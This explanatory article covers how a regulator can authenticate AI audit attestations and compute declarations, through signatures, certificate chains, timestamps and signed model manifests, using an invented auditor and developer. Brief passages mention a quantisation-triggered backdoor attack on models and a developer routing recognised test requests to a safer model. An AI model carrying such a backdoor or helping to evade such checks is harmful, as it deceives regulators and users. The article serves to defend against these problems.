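# Authenticating AI audit attestations and compute-usage declarations signed by different organisations

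## What is a signed attestation or declaration, and what would it mean for one to be genuine?

An audit attestation is a signed statement by an auditor that it examined a named AI system or organisation and reached a stated result. A compute-usage declaration is a signed statement of how much computing an organisation used, on which hardware, when and for what purpose. The people who receive these documents usually work elsewhere, often in another country, and did not observe the audit or the computation. Authenticating such a document means establishing where it came from and that nobody has altered it, which does not show that its contents are true.

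*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) names AI users, policymakers, investors and insurers as the groups that need a way to check whether promised safeguards exist. Much of the evidence is confidential and takes expertise to read, so in the paper's scheme an independent auditor examines the non-public material and outsiders get the auditor's conclusions. California's AB 1405, which became law on 9 September 2026, requires a registered AI auditor to give the audited company a report containing a signed and dated statement that the audit followed the act's rules (CalMatters, 2026). An outsider may well receive that report from the company, which has the most to gain from editing it. A companion act, SB 813, creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy group, told MLex (2026) that she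 expects 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit".

Compute declarations matter most to governments. Some laws attach duties to models trained with more than a set amount of compute, and a treaty might do the same. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues that states may refuse to limit their own AI development if they cannot trust other states to do likewise. Such rules therefore need one party to declare what computing took place and another to check the declaration.

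### An invented example

The companies, dates and figures in this example are made up. Larkfield is an auditing firm. Pellan, in the same country, develops AI models, and its newest is Pellan-3. In May 2026 Larkfield examined Pellan-3, and on 3 June it signed an attestation that the model's safeguards against use in cyberattacks met a named standard. Pellan signed its own declaration, stating that it trained Pellan-3 using 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP (floating-point operations, the individual arithmetic steps used to measure training compute) on 16,000 AI chips between 1 February and 30 April.

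Pellan rents those chips from Ostrow, a cloud company that holds the usage records showing which machines each customer had and for how long. In September, Pellan sends both documents to a regulator in a second country, where it wants to sell its model. The regulator has never heard of Larkfield, cannot see Ostrow's records and has no power to make anyone in the first country disclose their records.

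Larkfield and Pellan are the signers here, and the regulator is the verifier, the party that must decide whether to rely on the documents. Technical standards usually call a signer an "issuer" and a verifier a "relying party".

### Two meanings of "attestation"

The word "attestation" has different meanings in hardware security and in inspection and certification. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (RFC 9943), an internet standards document by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, quotes both definitions. In hardware security, attestation means that a device signs "a set of measurements securely stored in hardware" and the party that requested them checks both the signature and the measurements. In inspection and certification, it means that someone states, based on a decision they have made, that "fulfillment of specified requirements has been demonstrated".

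A chip in Ostrow's data centre could produce a hardware attestation by signing, with its own key, a fingerprint of the code it had loaded. A verifier could then tell which program was on the chip, but not whether the program was safe or the test it ran was sensible. Larkfield's audit attestation is a judgement by people who compared evidence with a standard. A claim that an evaluation "comes with an attestation" could therefore mean either that a chip signed a record of the code or that a firm vouched for the outcome, and a buyer who assumes the wrong meaning will misunderstand what the seller is offering. Birkholz and colleagues advise writers to qualify the term "attestation".

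ISO/IEC 17000, the certification vocabulary, also has a term for documents like Pellan's. Gaia-X's *Attestation*, a glossary entry from a European data-infrastructure project, reproduces an extract in which "declaration" is used for first-party attestation, where an organisation vouches for itself, and "certification" for third-party attestation. The term fits only approximately, because Pellan is stating a quantity rather than claiming to have met a requirement, but a compute declaration is also self-reported. According to the same entry, a statement of conformity does not by itself give any contractual or legal guarantee.

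### Hashes, key pairs and signatures

A digital signature starts from a hash. A hash function takes a file of any length and returns a short string of fixed length, so a one-page letter and the many gigabytes of a model's weights both come out as, say, 256 bits. *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (Barker, 2002) explains that any change to the file will almost certainly give a different hash. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), the US government's specification for signatures, lists two things that must be computationally infeasible: finding an input that produces a hash chosen in advance, and finding two different inputs with the same hash. The second matters for audits because, if Pellan could prepare a harsh report and a flattering one with the same hash, it could get Larkfield to sign the harsh one and then show the regulator the flattering one.

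A hash alone identifies nobody. Whoever rewrites a report can also compute the hash of the rewritten version. So the signer adds a pair of mathematically linked keys, and the procedure runs like this:

1. Larkfield generates a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key, which it gives to anyone who asks.
2. It computes the hash of the attestation and combines the hash with the private key. The result is the signature, a string of bits that accompanies the document.
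3. The regulator hashes the document it received, using the same hash function. It then feeds that hash, the signature and Larkfield's public key into a checking procedure, which returns yes or no.

RSA, one of three techniques that NIST approves, shows why step 3 works without the private key. A toy version uses the primes 3 and 11, whose product is 33. The public key is the pair (33, 3) and the private key is (33, 7). To sign an attestation whose hash is 4, Larkfield raises 4 to the power 7, which gives 16,384, and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature. To check it, the regulator raises 16 to the power 3, which gives 4,096, and divides by 33. The remainder is 4, which matches the hash of the document it received. If someone had altered the document so that it hashed to 9, the remainder of 4 would not match.

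The exponents 3 and 7 undo each other because their product, 21, leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20. Anyone who can split 33 back into its primes can therefore work out the private key, and with 33 that takes no effort at all. NIST requires a number of at least 2,048 bits, which is about 617 decimal digits, and splitting one of those is beyond any known method on existing computers. (Real implementations also pad the hash before signing.)

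A large quantum computer would change this, and NIST does not expect the three techniques in its 2023 standard to withstand one. NIST's *Digital Signatures* reports that in August 2024 the US Secretary of Commerce approved two signature standards designed to resist such machines. The choice of technique could matter for a compute declaration that has to serve as evidence in a treaty dispute fifteen years from now.

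### What a valid signature proves

When the arithmetic in step 3 comes out right, the regulator has learned only that somebody with access to the private key matching this public key signed exactly these bytes. Concluding that Larkfield signed them requires more, and NIST distinguishes the two stages. *Verification* is the arithmetic alone, while *validation* also requires assurance that the claimed signer owns the key pair, that the public key is mathematically sound, and that the signer possessed the private key when the signature was made.

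NIST warns that without assurance of who owns a key, forging a signature is no harder than lying about one's name. Anyone can generate a valid key pair, sign a message and claim to be the President of the United States, and the signature will verify. The usual remedy is a certificate, a signed statement by a party the verifier already trusts that a given key belongs to a given organisation. But NIST also warns that if the certifying party doesn't make applicants prove that they hold the private key, a dishonest applicant can have their own name attached to someone else's public key, and then claim authorship of whatever that other party has signed.

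A valid signature is also evidence that the regulator can show to others, such as a court, because only the holder of the private key should have been able to make it. This is called non-repudiation. NIST notes that the security of the whole system depends on the signer keeping its private key secret. Someone who stole Larkfield's key could produce signatures that are mathematically indistinguishable from Larkfield's own.

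According to NIST, a failed signature check shows only that the signature does not verify for that data with that key and format. It permits no conclusion about whether the data is correct. For example, an e-mail system that rewrites line endings can break the signature on an honest report.

The signature also covers only the bytes that were signed. In the format that Birkholz and colleagues specify, it covers a statement's protected header but not its unprotected one, so anyone along the way can change the unprotected header and the signature will still verify. Anyone could likewise change Pellan's covering letter, including any claims in it about the audit, without invalidating the signature.

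### Six things a verifier may want to know

The regulator has six things to check about Larkfield's attestation and Pellan's declaration: identity, integrity, authority, subject, currency and truth. The arithmetic confirms integrity, and also identity once the regulator has a public key it can trust. The regulator needs information from outside the signature to check the other four.

*Identity* is the question of who signed. Suppose a fraudster generates a key pair, labels it "Larkfield" and e-mails the regulator a favourable attestation with the public key attached. The signature verifies because the fraudster supplied both the signature and the key used to check it.

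*Integrity* means that the text hasn't changed since the signer signed it. Suppose Larkfield's report lists two failed tests, and Pellan deletes that paragraph before forwarding the report to the regulator. The regulator won't notice the deletion if the report has only a scanned ink signature on its last page, but a digital signature over the whole file will fail verification.

A genuine attestation also requires *authority*, meaning that the signer was entitled to make the statement. A junior employee at Larkfield might use the firm's key to sign a report that no partner approved. The firm itself may also lack authority. From 1 January 2029, according to CalMatters, California will bar unregistered persons from conducting the audits that AB 1405 covers. An unregistered firm's signature would still verify after that date.

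The *subject* is the model, audit or machines that the document concerns. Pellan might ship three builds under the name "Pellan-3", of which Larkfield tested the one with the strictest filters, while customers abroad get another. The attestation is not forged and is accurate, but only about the build Larkfield tested. In the scheme of Birkholz and colleagues, the signer defines the identifier for the subject, so a matching name is weak evidence that the subject is the same. A compute declaration has the same problem if it refers to "the main cluster" and Ostrow runs several.

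A document that was accurate when signed can also be out of date by the time someone reads it, which is the problem of *currency*. If Pellan retrains its model in July, the attestation the regulator holds in September describes a system that no longer exists in that form. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion may become misleading in some respects "within days or weeks", and they want findings to state the conditions under which they are valid and to lapse when those conditions fail. Conversely, Birkholz and colleagues point out that a signature may stop verifying after its expiry date even though the signed item is still good. The date on a document also doesn't establish when the signer signed it. NIST (2009) observed that a signing time written into a message gives no assurance unless the verifier can trust its accuracy. NIST (2025) has since proposed withdrawing that guidance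 in favour of newer time-stamping standards, but the observation still holds.

The last question is whether the statement is *true*. Pellan may have used twice the computing it declared, and its signature on the lower figure would still be valid. Birkholz and colleagues state that signers can make false statements intentionally or by mistake, and that entering a statement in a public log proves only that the signer produced it. An auditor might sign for work it never did, or do the work honestly and still be wrong because it relied on what the developer chose to show it. Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels of assurance. At the lower levels the auditor relies more on information from the company, and only at the highest can it rule out materially significant deception. They place the best current practice at level 1 and consider levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible. On that assessment,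 even a careful audit attestation today relies partly on the developer's own claims.

To be true, a compute declaration must also be complete. Baker and colleagues separate checking a party's declared uses from ruling out undeclared ones. The second task means accounting for all the work done in known data centres and then establishing that there are no hidden data centres. Ostrow's records might confirm every line of Pellan's declaration even if Pellan trained part of the model on chips that it rented from someone else and did not declare.

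## How can a verifier tie a signing key to an organisation it does not know?

Somebody other than the sender has to confirm that the key is Larkfield's, because a valid signature does not show the regulator whose key it is. A certificate authority does this. It is a company or public body that checks who applicants are and issues their certificates. The regulator must then decide whether to believe the authority. That authority may hold a certificate from a second authority, and so on until the regulator reaches a key it already accepts, called its trust anchor.

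### Checking a chain of certificates

Most certificates use the X.509 format. Cooper (2008), in *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Certificate and Certificate Revocation List (CRL) Profile*, sets out the standard procedure for checking them. Suppose that Larkfield got its certificate from Tessel, a commercial authority, and that Tessel got its own from Corvane, the national authority in Larkfield's country (both invented). If the regulator accepts Corvane as a trust anchor, it proceeds like this:

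1. It starts with Corvane's name and public key. It must have obtained these by some separate route that it trusts, because nothing in the procedure can check them.
2. It examines Tessel's certificate. Corvane's key must verify the signature, the certificate must name Corvane as issuer, today's date must fall within the validity period, and Corvane must not have revoked the certificate. The certificate must also mark Tessel as an authority that may certify others.
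3. It takes Tessel's name and public key from that certificate and uses them to examine Larkfield's certificate, again checking the signature, issuer, dates and revocation.
4. It takes Larkfield's public key from the second certificate and uses it to verify the signature on the attestation.

The mark in step 2 matters because without it any customer of Tessel could issue certificates in other firms' names. Corvane can also restrict Tessel to certain names, such as those in one country, and an authority further down the chain can narrow that limit but not widen it. The regulator can set its own limits before it starts checking the chain. The IETF, which publishes internet standards, has a format for attaching limits to the trust anchor itself, so the regulator could accept Corvane only for firms in Corvane's own country.

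Certificate authorities announce revocations in a signed list that they reissue at intervals, or through an online service that answers queries about individual certificates. An entry in the list can include a reason code, which distinguishes a stolen key from a change in the holder's affiliation. A verifier might reasonably treat old signatures differently in these two cases.

All this links a name to a key, but if two firms are called Larkfield, the regulator still has to work out which one holds the certificate. The link also doesn't show how carefully Tessel checked its applicant. A certificate can identify the policy under which the authority issued it, and the regulator can refuse certificates whose policy isn't on its list of acceptable ones, but someone has to read the policies to compile that list.

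### When the two sides share no trust anchor

If the regulator has never heard of Corvane, it has no key to start from in step 1. For a single document, it can instead find Larkfield in its country's company register, contact it at the address given there and ask a director to confirm the hash of the public key. This would be tedious for hundreds of auditors, and the regulator would have to ask again each time an auditor replaced its key.

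Authorities can instead certify each other. If the regulator's national authority signs a certificate for Corvane's key, the regulator can start from its own authority and continue through Corvane and Tessel to Larkfield, with the same checks at every step. However, this can require many agreements. N organisations need up to N(N − 1)/2 pairs of certificates, according to Zhao and Smith in *Modeling and Evaluation of Certification Path Discovery in the Emerging Global PKI*. Twenty organisations would therefore need up to 190 pairs, and a twenty-first would add up to 20 more.

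With a bridge authority, each organisation exchanges certificates only with the bridge, so 20 organisations need 20 links and a twenty-first adds one more. The regulator's own authority remains its trust anchor, and the certificate chain runs from that authority through the bridge to Corvane. Zhao and Smith list bridges serving US federal agencies, universities, drug companies and aerospace firms. The federal bridge still operates and is moving to a new signing key this year. CertiPath, the aerospace bridge, updated its entry conditions in January, according to Spencer's *Criteria and Methodologies* (2026).

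The saving can be smaller than the arithmetic suggests. iTecSpec's *Issues with the Bridge CA approach*, a copy of part of a telecoms standard, says that an operator that limits which partners it accepts through a bridge has to reissue its certificate for the bridge whenever it makes a new roaming agreement. That takes as much signing work as certifying the partner directly. The 20 links are also only technical. Galexia's *PKI Interoperability Models* (2005) treats the political and contractual process of recognising another country's certificates separately, and a bridge doesn't remove the need for it.

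Linking authorities also creates unintended trust. *Certification Path Building* (Cooper, 2005) warns that if authority A certifies B and B certifies C, a verifier that relies on A may accept C's certificates, although A never examined C. A strict authority that links with a lax one also weakens the assurance its own users get. Finding a chain can also be hard, and Cooper's example of six interlinked authorities has 5,092,429 possible routes between one authority and a certificate issued by another.

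Under the European Union's eIDAS regulation, each member state supervises "qualified" providers of certificates and publishes a signed list of them. The European Commission publishes a signed list of these national lists, so a verifier that accepts the Commission's key can follow the lists to any qualified provider. The regulation also defines the electronic seal, which is the equivalent of a signature for an organisation. EU courts presume that a document with a qualified seal is unaltered and comes from the organisation named, but they do not presume that its contents are true. If Larkfield were a Dutch firm, it could buy a qualified seal. A regulator outside the EU could consult the EU's lists, but its own law might give the seal no special weight.

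In a federation, organisations agree to common rules, and an operator publishes a signed register of members and their keys. Universities use federations so that a researcher from one can log in to services at another. AI regulators could set one up for auditors if they agreed on who may join.

The verifiable Legal Entity Identifier (vLEI) deals with ambiguous names. The ordinary Legal Entity Identifier is a 20-character code for a single organisation, which financial regulators use to identify the parties to transactions. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) oversees the codes and approves issuers of the vLEI, a signed credential that ties a code to keys the organisation controls. An organisation can also have credentials for named people in named roles, so a regulator could check that the person who signed for Larkfield was one of its partners. That is some evidence that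 the person had authority to sign for the firm, but the regulator would still need a register of auditors to check that the firm has the right to conduct audits.

| Remedy | Whom the regulator must trust | Who can withdraw the link | Main use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise cross-certification | Its own authority and every authority that one certifies | Either authority, by revoking the certificate it gave the other | Links between government or company authorities |
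| Bridge | Its own authority, the bridge operator and the authorities it admits | The operator, for any member; a member, for its own link | US government agencies and their contractors |
| EU trusted lists | The Commission, national supervisors and listed providers | A supervisor, for a provider; a provider, for a certificate | Contracts and official documents in the EU |
| Federation | The operator and its admission checks | The operator, by removing a member | Logins between universities |
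| vLEI | GLEIF and its approved issuers | GLEIF, for an issuer; an issuer, for an organisation | Early use in corporate reporting |

None of these appears to be in established use for AI audit attestations or compute declarations. The closest activity is in identifying AI agents, software that acts on a user's behalf. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, found that products for this purpose issue credentials in incompatible formats and start from different trust anchors. They also judge that the EU's updated eIDAS rules, which require digital identity wallets, suit citizens rather than agents. An auditing firm is an easier case than an agent because it is a legal entity, and the existing schemes were built for legal entities. Larkfield could already seal a PDF, but regulators haven't agreed which authorities' certificates to accept on such a document.

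### DigiNotar: a trusted authority that certified impostors

All of these remedies depend on the authorities keeping control of their own keys. DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, lost that control in 2011. Browsers worldwide accepted its certificates, and it issued certificates for Dutch government services and qualified certificates for electronic signatures with the same legal force as handwritten ones. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), the final report of the security firm Fox-IT, found that an intruder entered DigiNotar's outer network on 17 June, reached the part that held the certificate servers on 1 July and issued the first rogue certificate on 10 July.

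DigiNotar detected the breach on 19 July, revoked the rogue certificates it knew about, and by the end of the month believed it had contained the intrusion. But it had missed a certificate covering all of Google's subdomains. According to the SANS Internet Storm Center, browsers were checking that certificate with DigiNotar's online status service from 4 August until DigiNotar revoked it on 29 August. During those weeks attackers used it to pose as Google. Hoogstraaten and colleagues counted 298,140 affected internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran, but consider this only a rough guide to the number of people affected.

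A browser that followed the procedure correctly would have accepted the false certificate, because DigiNotar's real key had signed it, its dates were current and DigiNotar had not revoked it. The intruder only needed to control the server while the key was active, and did not have to steal the key from the secure hardware that held it.

The investigators identified 531 rogue certificates but could not confirm that the list was complete. The intruder had taken over all eight certificate servers and tampered with the logs, which DigiNotar kept on those same servers. An authority cannot list a certificate as revoked if it doesn't know the certificate exists. The intruder might also have made certificates with the same serial numbers and dates as genuine ones. Hoogstraaten and colleagues concluded that nobody could rely on any certificate from the affected authorities, so DigiNotar's legitimate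 customers lost theirs too. The company went bankrupt, and *Operation Black Tulip*, from the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, criticises it for not reporting the attack at once.

If the same thing happened to Tessel, an intruder could obtain a certificate in Larkfield's name for a key of their own and sign a favourable attestation of Pellan-3. Larkfield could not prevent this by protecting its own key. Official status offers limited protection, since one of the servers the intruder took over at DigiNotar issued the qualified certificates. Cooper (2005) points out that losing control of any one authority on a verifier's list of trust anchors may compromise the whole system. That is a good reason for a regulator to keep its list short and limit what it accepts from each authority. Browsers are a poor model, since their lists included more than a hundred authorities when Cooper wrote.

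### Keeping a signature usable for ten years

Suppose Larkfield's certificate is valid from January 2026 to December 2028, and a court wants to see Larkfield's attestation in 2036. The standard procedure tests certificates against the current date, so the check fails from January 2029 even though nobody has changed the document. Software may test against a past date instead, but Cooper (2008) notes that a certificate cannot be validated for a time outside its validity period. The court therefore has to show that the signature existed before the certificate expired, and the date typed on the report isn't evidence of that.

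Theft is harder to deal with than expiry. Say a thief copies Larkfield's private key on 1 February 2028 and Larkfield finds out in May. Tessel revokes the certificate on 10 May. It can also record 1 February as the "invalidity date", the date from which it knows or suspects that someone else had the key. The thief then writes a false attestation, dates it 3 June 2026 and signs it. The false document and the real one both verify with the same key and bear the same date. Without independent evidence of when each signature was made, the court has no cryptographic reason to prefer one over the other.

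A trusted timestamp supplies that evidence. In June 2026 Larkfield computes a hash of the signed attestation and sends the hash, but not the report, to a timestamping authority, which adds the current time and signs the hash and time together. This shows that Larkfield's signature existed by that time, well before the theft. The thief cannot get a timestamp for the forgery dated earlier than 2028. A receipt from a public log can serve the same purpose, but Birkholz and colleagues specify that the verifier must already know the log's key, so it also needs a trust anchor for the log.

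Timestamps don't settle every dispute. If Larkfield regretted an honest attestation, it could claim that somebody had stolen its key before June 2026. The invalidity date in the revocation entry may be in the past, but the entry also shows when the authority processed the revocation. A court could see that Larkfield reported the theft two years late, and would have to judge whether to believe it.

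Whoever keeps the attestation should also store the certificate chain, evidence from 2026 that none of its certificates had been revoked, and the timestamp. By 2036 Larkfield will have replaced its key, perhaps more than once, and Tessel may no longer exist. The timestamping authority's key will age too, so whoever keeps the archive must timestamp the whole bundle again before the old timestamp becomes unreliable.

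*Enforcement Attestation Receipts for AI Inference Decisions* (Chueayen, 2026) proposes a short signed record that a request to an AI model was allowed or blocked, but it leaves most of the work of tying the signing key to an organisation to others. It is an informational, individual Internet-Draft from August 2026, not an adopted standard, and expires on 9 February 2027 unless renewed. It covers single decisions by a running system rather than audits, but an audit attestation in a similar format would have the same problems.

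Each record includes the signer's public key, and Chueayen requires the verifier to compare this with a copy obtained separately. The draft doesn't cover how to get that copy, how to replace or revoke keys, or how to decide whether a key was valid at a past date. The signer also chooses the time in the record, so if someone later steals the key, the format offers no way to tell earlier records from forgeries, as Chueayen acknowledges. The draft suggests public logs or outside witnesses as possible remedies but doesn't specify one. Leaving this open is defensible for a small format, as long as buyers don't mistake it for a complete system.

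A second draft, *Compliance Receipts Profile* (2026), covers records of AI agents' actions and sets stricter requirements on time. It requires at least one independent timestamp and a minimum retention period. A later revision by Gomes Marques, also a draft, adds rules on revocation and on the identity of the signing service.

The owner of a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could forge backdated signatures from any organisation that had used a vulnerable signature technique, as if every such organisation's key had been stolen. Chueayen's format uses one such technique, Ed25519. Each record's version number determines its signature technique, so a later version could switch to a quantum-resistant one, but that would not protect records already signed. A timestamp could again protect those, if it is made with a quantum-resistant signature before such a computer exists.

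New documents can carry two signatures during the transition. *attest* (Martinalli, 2026), a draft format for shop receipts, can optionally combine Ed25519 with the quantum-resistant ML-DSA-65. The ML-DSA-65 signature takes up 3,309 bytes and the Ed25519 signature 64, a difference that hardly matters for an audit report. Replacing the keys higher up the certificate chain is the larger job. If Larkfield adopts a resistant signature while Corvane still certifies Tessel with RSA, an attacker with a quantum computer can forge Corvane's signature on a new certificate and ignore Larkfield's key.

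## How is a signature tied to one model, one audit and one date?

Even when the regulator knows that Larkfield signed an attestation, Pellan could claim that it covers something it doesn't, such as a newer build or a harder test. Larkfield can prevent this only by including in the signed text every detail that Pellan might want to swap.

In-toto, an open-source project for recording how software is made, offers a common format for such text. Its *Statement layer specification* divides a statement into a subject and a predicate, with a label for the predicate's type. The subject is one or more files, each identified by a hash and optionally a name, and the predicate is whatever the signer claims about them. Software matches subjects only by hash, so naming another build "Pellan-3" does not make the statement apply to it.

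Larkfield may list hashes from several algorithms for one file, and under in-toto's rules two lists match if any one hash matches. If one of those algorithms is broken, as MD5 is, Pellan could prepare two different models that match, so the regulator should ignore hashes from algorithms it hasn't approved.

The in-toto predicate for test results has fields for the outcome, the configuration, a web link and the tests that passed, failed or gave warnings. An audit attestation also needs a scope, exclusions, limits and an expiry date. Anyone can propose a new predicate type to in-toto, so auditors could agree on one.

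### Signing the model's files

A large model consists of many files, including its weights, its settings and the tokenizer that splits text into units the model can process. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper by an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, recommends one signature over a list of all the files. For Pellan-3, the work has four steps:

1. Pellan's software computes a hash of each file. It can split very large files into pieces and hash the pieces in parallel.
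2. It writes the file paths and hashes into a list called a manifest, in a fixed order and layout so that everyone gets the same bytes. It can then hash the manifest to get a single root hash that stands for the whole model.
3. Pellan signs the manifest. The software puts the manifest and signature in an "envelope", adds the certificate or public key needed to check them, and saves the result as a separate file. The model files don't change.
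4. Whoever receives the model verifies the signature, hashes the files on their own disk and compares the results with the manifest. Every file they intend to use must match.

If each file has its own signature, someone could combine the weights from one release with the settings from another, and every signature would still verify. A signed manifest prevents this. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) demonstrates the method on a small IBM model. The tester signed the model and then deleted one settings file, and verification failed.

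The signature covers only what is in the manifest. By default, the software described in Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) skips files belonging to the version-control system Git. The signature also can't cover a safety filter that runs on another server unless Pellan includes the filter's files.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has published this format as OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), which uses a simple envelope called DSSE. CoSAI considers two older alternatives, COSE and PKCS#7, better suited to complex workflows but harder to implement. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) calls OMS ready for adoption, although Sigstore still labelled its software "alpha" in October 2025. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue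 since March 2025. OpenSSF has also integrated the format into Google's Kaggle.

These are publishers' signatures, and they show that a model is the one its publisher released. Larkfield has to sign a separate statement that cites the same root hash. It should compute that hash from the files it tested, because an insider at Pellan could alter the model between the test and the release.

### A specimen attestation

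Larkfield's attestation of Pellan-3 might read as follows, with invented entries and shortened hashes.

| Field | Entry | Misuse it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Pellan-3, build 3.0.2, root hash 7d52…e90b | Presenting it for another build |
| Configuration | Hashes of the system prompt template, safety filter and sampling settings | Weakening the safeguards around the same weights |
| Test | Cyber-misuse suite 4.1, hashes of its code and data | Claiming that the model passed a different test |
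| Scope | Text requests in English through the customer interface | Claiming results for other uses |
| Exclusions | Fine-tuned copies; use with code-running tools | Treating untested uses as approved |
| Dates | Tested 4–29 May 2026; signed 3 June 2026 | Passing off old tests as recent |
| Result | Refused 588 of 600 harmful requests (98%); the standard requires 95% | Rounding up to "safe" |
| Limits | Pellan operated the machines; Larkfield did not see the training data | Overstating what Larkfield checked |
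| Full report | Hash of the 60-page report | Editing the report |
| Expiry | 3 December 2026, or earlier if a hash in the first two rows changes | Relying on it after an update |

The attestation hasn't expired by September, but the regulator should still ask Pellan for a newly signed statement of the root hash and configuration now in use.

Larkfield can publish the hashes of its test data without revealing the questions. In a dispute, it can show the data to a court, which can hash it and compare the result with the published hashes. The test settings may need to be public, though. *Attestable Audit* (2026), a design for auditing private source code, puts hashes of the code and its build settings in one report with the audit configuration and the verdict. The code stays secret, but the audit configuration is public because the meaning of the verdict depends on it. If an AI system did the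 auditing, for example, readers can see what prompts it received.

Some testing tools don't produce signed results yet. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026), a proposed common format for testing AI agents, acknowledges that anyone who handles its current reports could edit them. Its developers plan to add hashes and signatures.

### Bills of materials, and a platform that signs them

An AI bill of materials is an inventory of the models, datasets and software in an AI system. In May, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a voluntary list of what the inventory should contain, including the model's hash and hash algorithm, the model it was derived from, a timestamp and the signature of whoever compiled the inventory. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) proposes tying datasets to the inventory cryptographically,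 because including the raw data is often impractical or undesirable.

*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) used a tool that compiles inventories from what developers have published on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Signing such an inventory would make later changes to the developer's description detectable, but nobody would have observed the training to check that the description was accurate.

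*AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype platform that trains a model and signs a record of the run. An engineer submits a dataset, a model and training settings. The platform trains the model in an isolated container, records the software environment, and hashes the inputs and outputs. It signs both the record and a bill of materials with its own key. The engineer never holds that key and can't run code on the training machines, so they can't falsify the record without breaking into the platform.

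A verifier can use the platform to make four checks:

- On the whole bill of materials, it checks the format, the signature and the linked training record.
- It can check the training record by itself.
- It can compare one file with the hash in the record.
- It can hash every file in the platform's storage again and look for changes.

The last check covers only the platform's own storage, so a copy running on Ostrow's servers could still differ. A regulator that doubts the platform's answers should check the signatures on its own computer, using the platform's public key.

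Producing the bill of materials took between 0.35 and 0.39 seconds on average. That added about 3% to a training run of 5 passes through the data, which took 13 seconds, and less than 0.2% to a run of 100 passes, which took 231 seconds. The researchers ran these tests on a single computer with a consumer graphics card. Larger models take longer to hash, but a terabyte of weights would take about 17 minutes at one gigabyte per second, which is negligible compared with months of training.

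The bigger obstacle is that the platform accepts only approved workflows, currently classification and regression in TensorFlow. Pellan trains a language model on 16,000 chips with its own code, and the platform has to forbid custom code for its guarantees to hold. Vandendriessche and colleagues call the system a proof of concept and acknowledge that it would not notice poisoned data in a valid format. They also suggest that a government consumer-protection agency could back such a platform, which would help if verifiers didn't trust a cloud company to report on its own customers.

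### Models that change after the audit

A model's files can change without its behaviour changing, and vice versa. If Pellan saves identical weights in another file format, the hashes change but the model's answers may not. If it deletes a line from the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before each user's request), the model files stay the same but the model may start helping with attacks. Comparing hashes therefore shows only whether Larkfield tested these exact files.

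Suppose a bank fine-tunes Pellan-3 by training it further on the bank's own documents. The weights change, so the root hash no longer matches. CoSAI wants the producer to create a new signature for every such derivative, and the bank can name Pellan-3 as the parent in its bill of materials. But naming the parent doesn't show that the safeguards survived the extra training. The regulator can ask Larkfield to repeat the relevant tests on the bank's copy and sign a short supplement containing both hashes.

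Quantisation makes a model cheaper to run by storing its weights with less precision, but this changes the model's hash. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a signed record that links the hash of the quantised copy to that of the original. The record also identifies the conversion tool and gives the rounding error in each layer, since an unusually large error might indicate tampering. The proposal is one company's draft standard, which expired on 2 October.

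*Attestable Audits* (2025), an earlier paper with nearly the same title as the source-code design, uses such a link in the other direction. The auditor tests the quantised copy, and a signed record of the conversion lets the result apply to the full model.

Neither approach shows that the two versions behave alike. Small errors in the weights don't guarantee small differences in the answers, and Sharif cites an attack in which models look harmless at full precision but turn malicious once quantised, with a reported success rate of 88.7%. If Pellan's customers get the quantised copy, Larkfield should test that copy.

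Hashing system prompts and filters too would tie the signature to them. In *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), a funding agency signs and publishes the approved hashes of the model, the prompt template, the scoring rubric and the software that runs the model. Hashing the template makes sense because a completed prompt may contain the date or the user's name, so its hash would keep changing. A developer that revises its filter every week would still need a new attestation each time, unless the auditor approves in advance which changes are minor.

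### When the verifier can reach only an API

Pellan offers Pellan-3 only through an API, which lets customers send requests to the model on Ostrow's servers, so the regulator has no files to hash. It can require Pellan to sign a dated statement of the root hash and configuration it is serving, which would at least make Pellan accountable if the statement is false. It could also have Larkfield hash the files at the data centre, although that covers only the day of the visit.

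The regulator can also repeat part of the test through an ordinary customer account and compare failure rates. It shouldn't expect identical answers, because models usually choose words partly at random. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) warns that a third party can't reproduce a recorded output by running the model again. Larkfield found that Pellan-3 failed to refuse 2% of harmful requests, so a sample of 100 such requests should produce about two failures, with a standard deviation of about 1.4. Three failures would be unremarkable, but ten would be very hard to explain by chance.

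A normal failure rate is weaker evidence, since a different model might score the same. Pellan could also recognise the test requests and send them to a safer model. Once the regulator has used a request, it is no longer secret from Pellan.

Specialised hardware could hash the weights and the software as the model runs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimated that it would be one to four years before this hardware could be used to show that the evaluated and deployed models are the same. It noted that the check could be done without such hardware but would then be easier to fake. Whether hardware can prove that a particular answer came from the audited model is a separate problem.

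### Audits of practices

Larkfield might instead audit Pellan's internal practices, such as who can approve a release or how staff report incidents. An in-toto subject must have a hash, but an organisation doesn't have one. Larkfield could use its own report as the subject, but the hash would then identify only the report.

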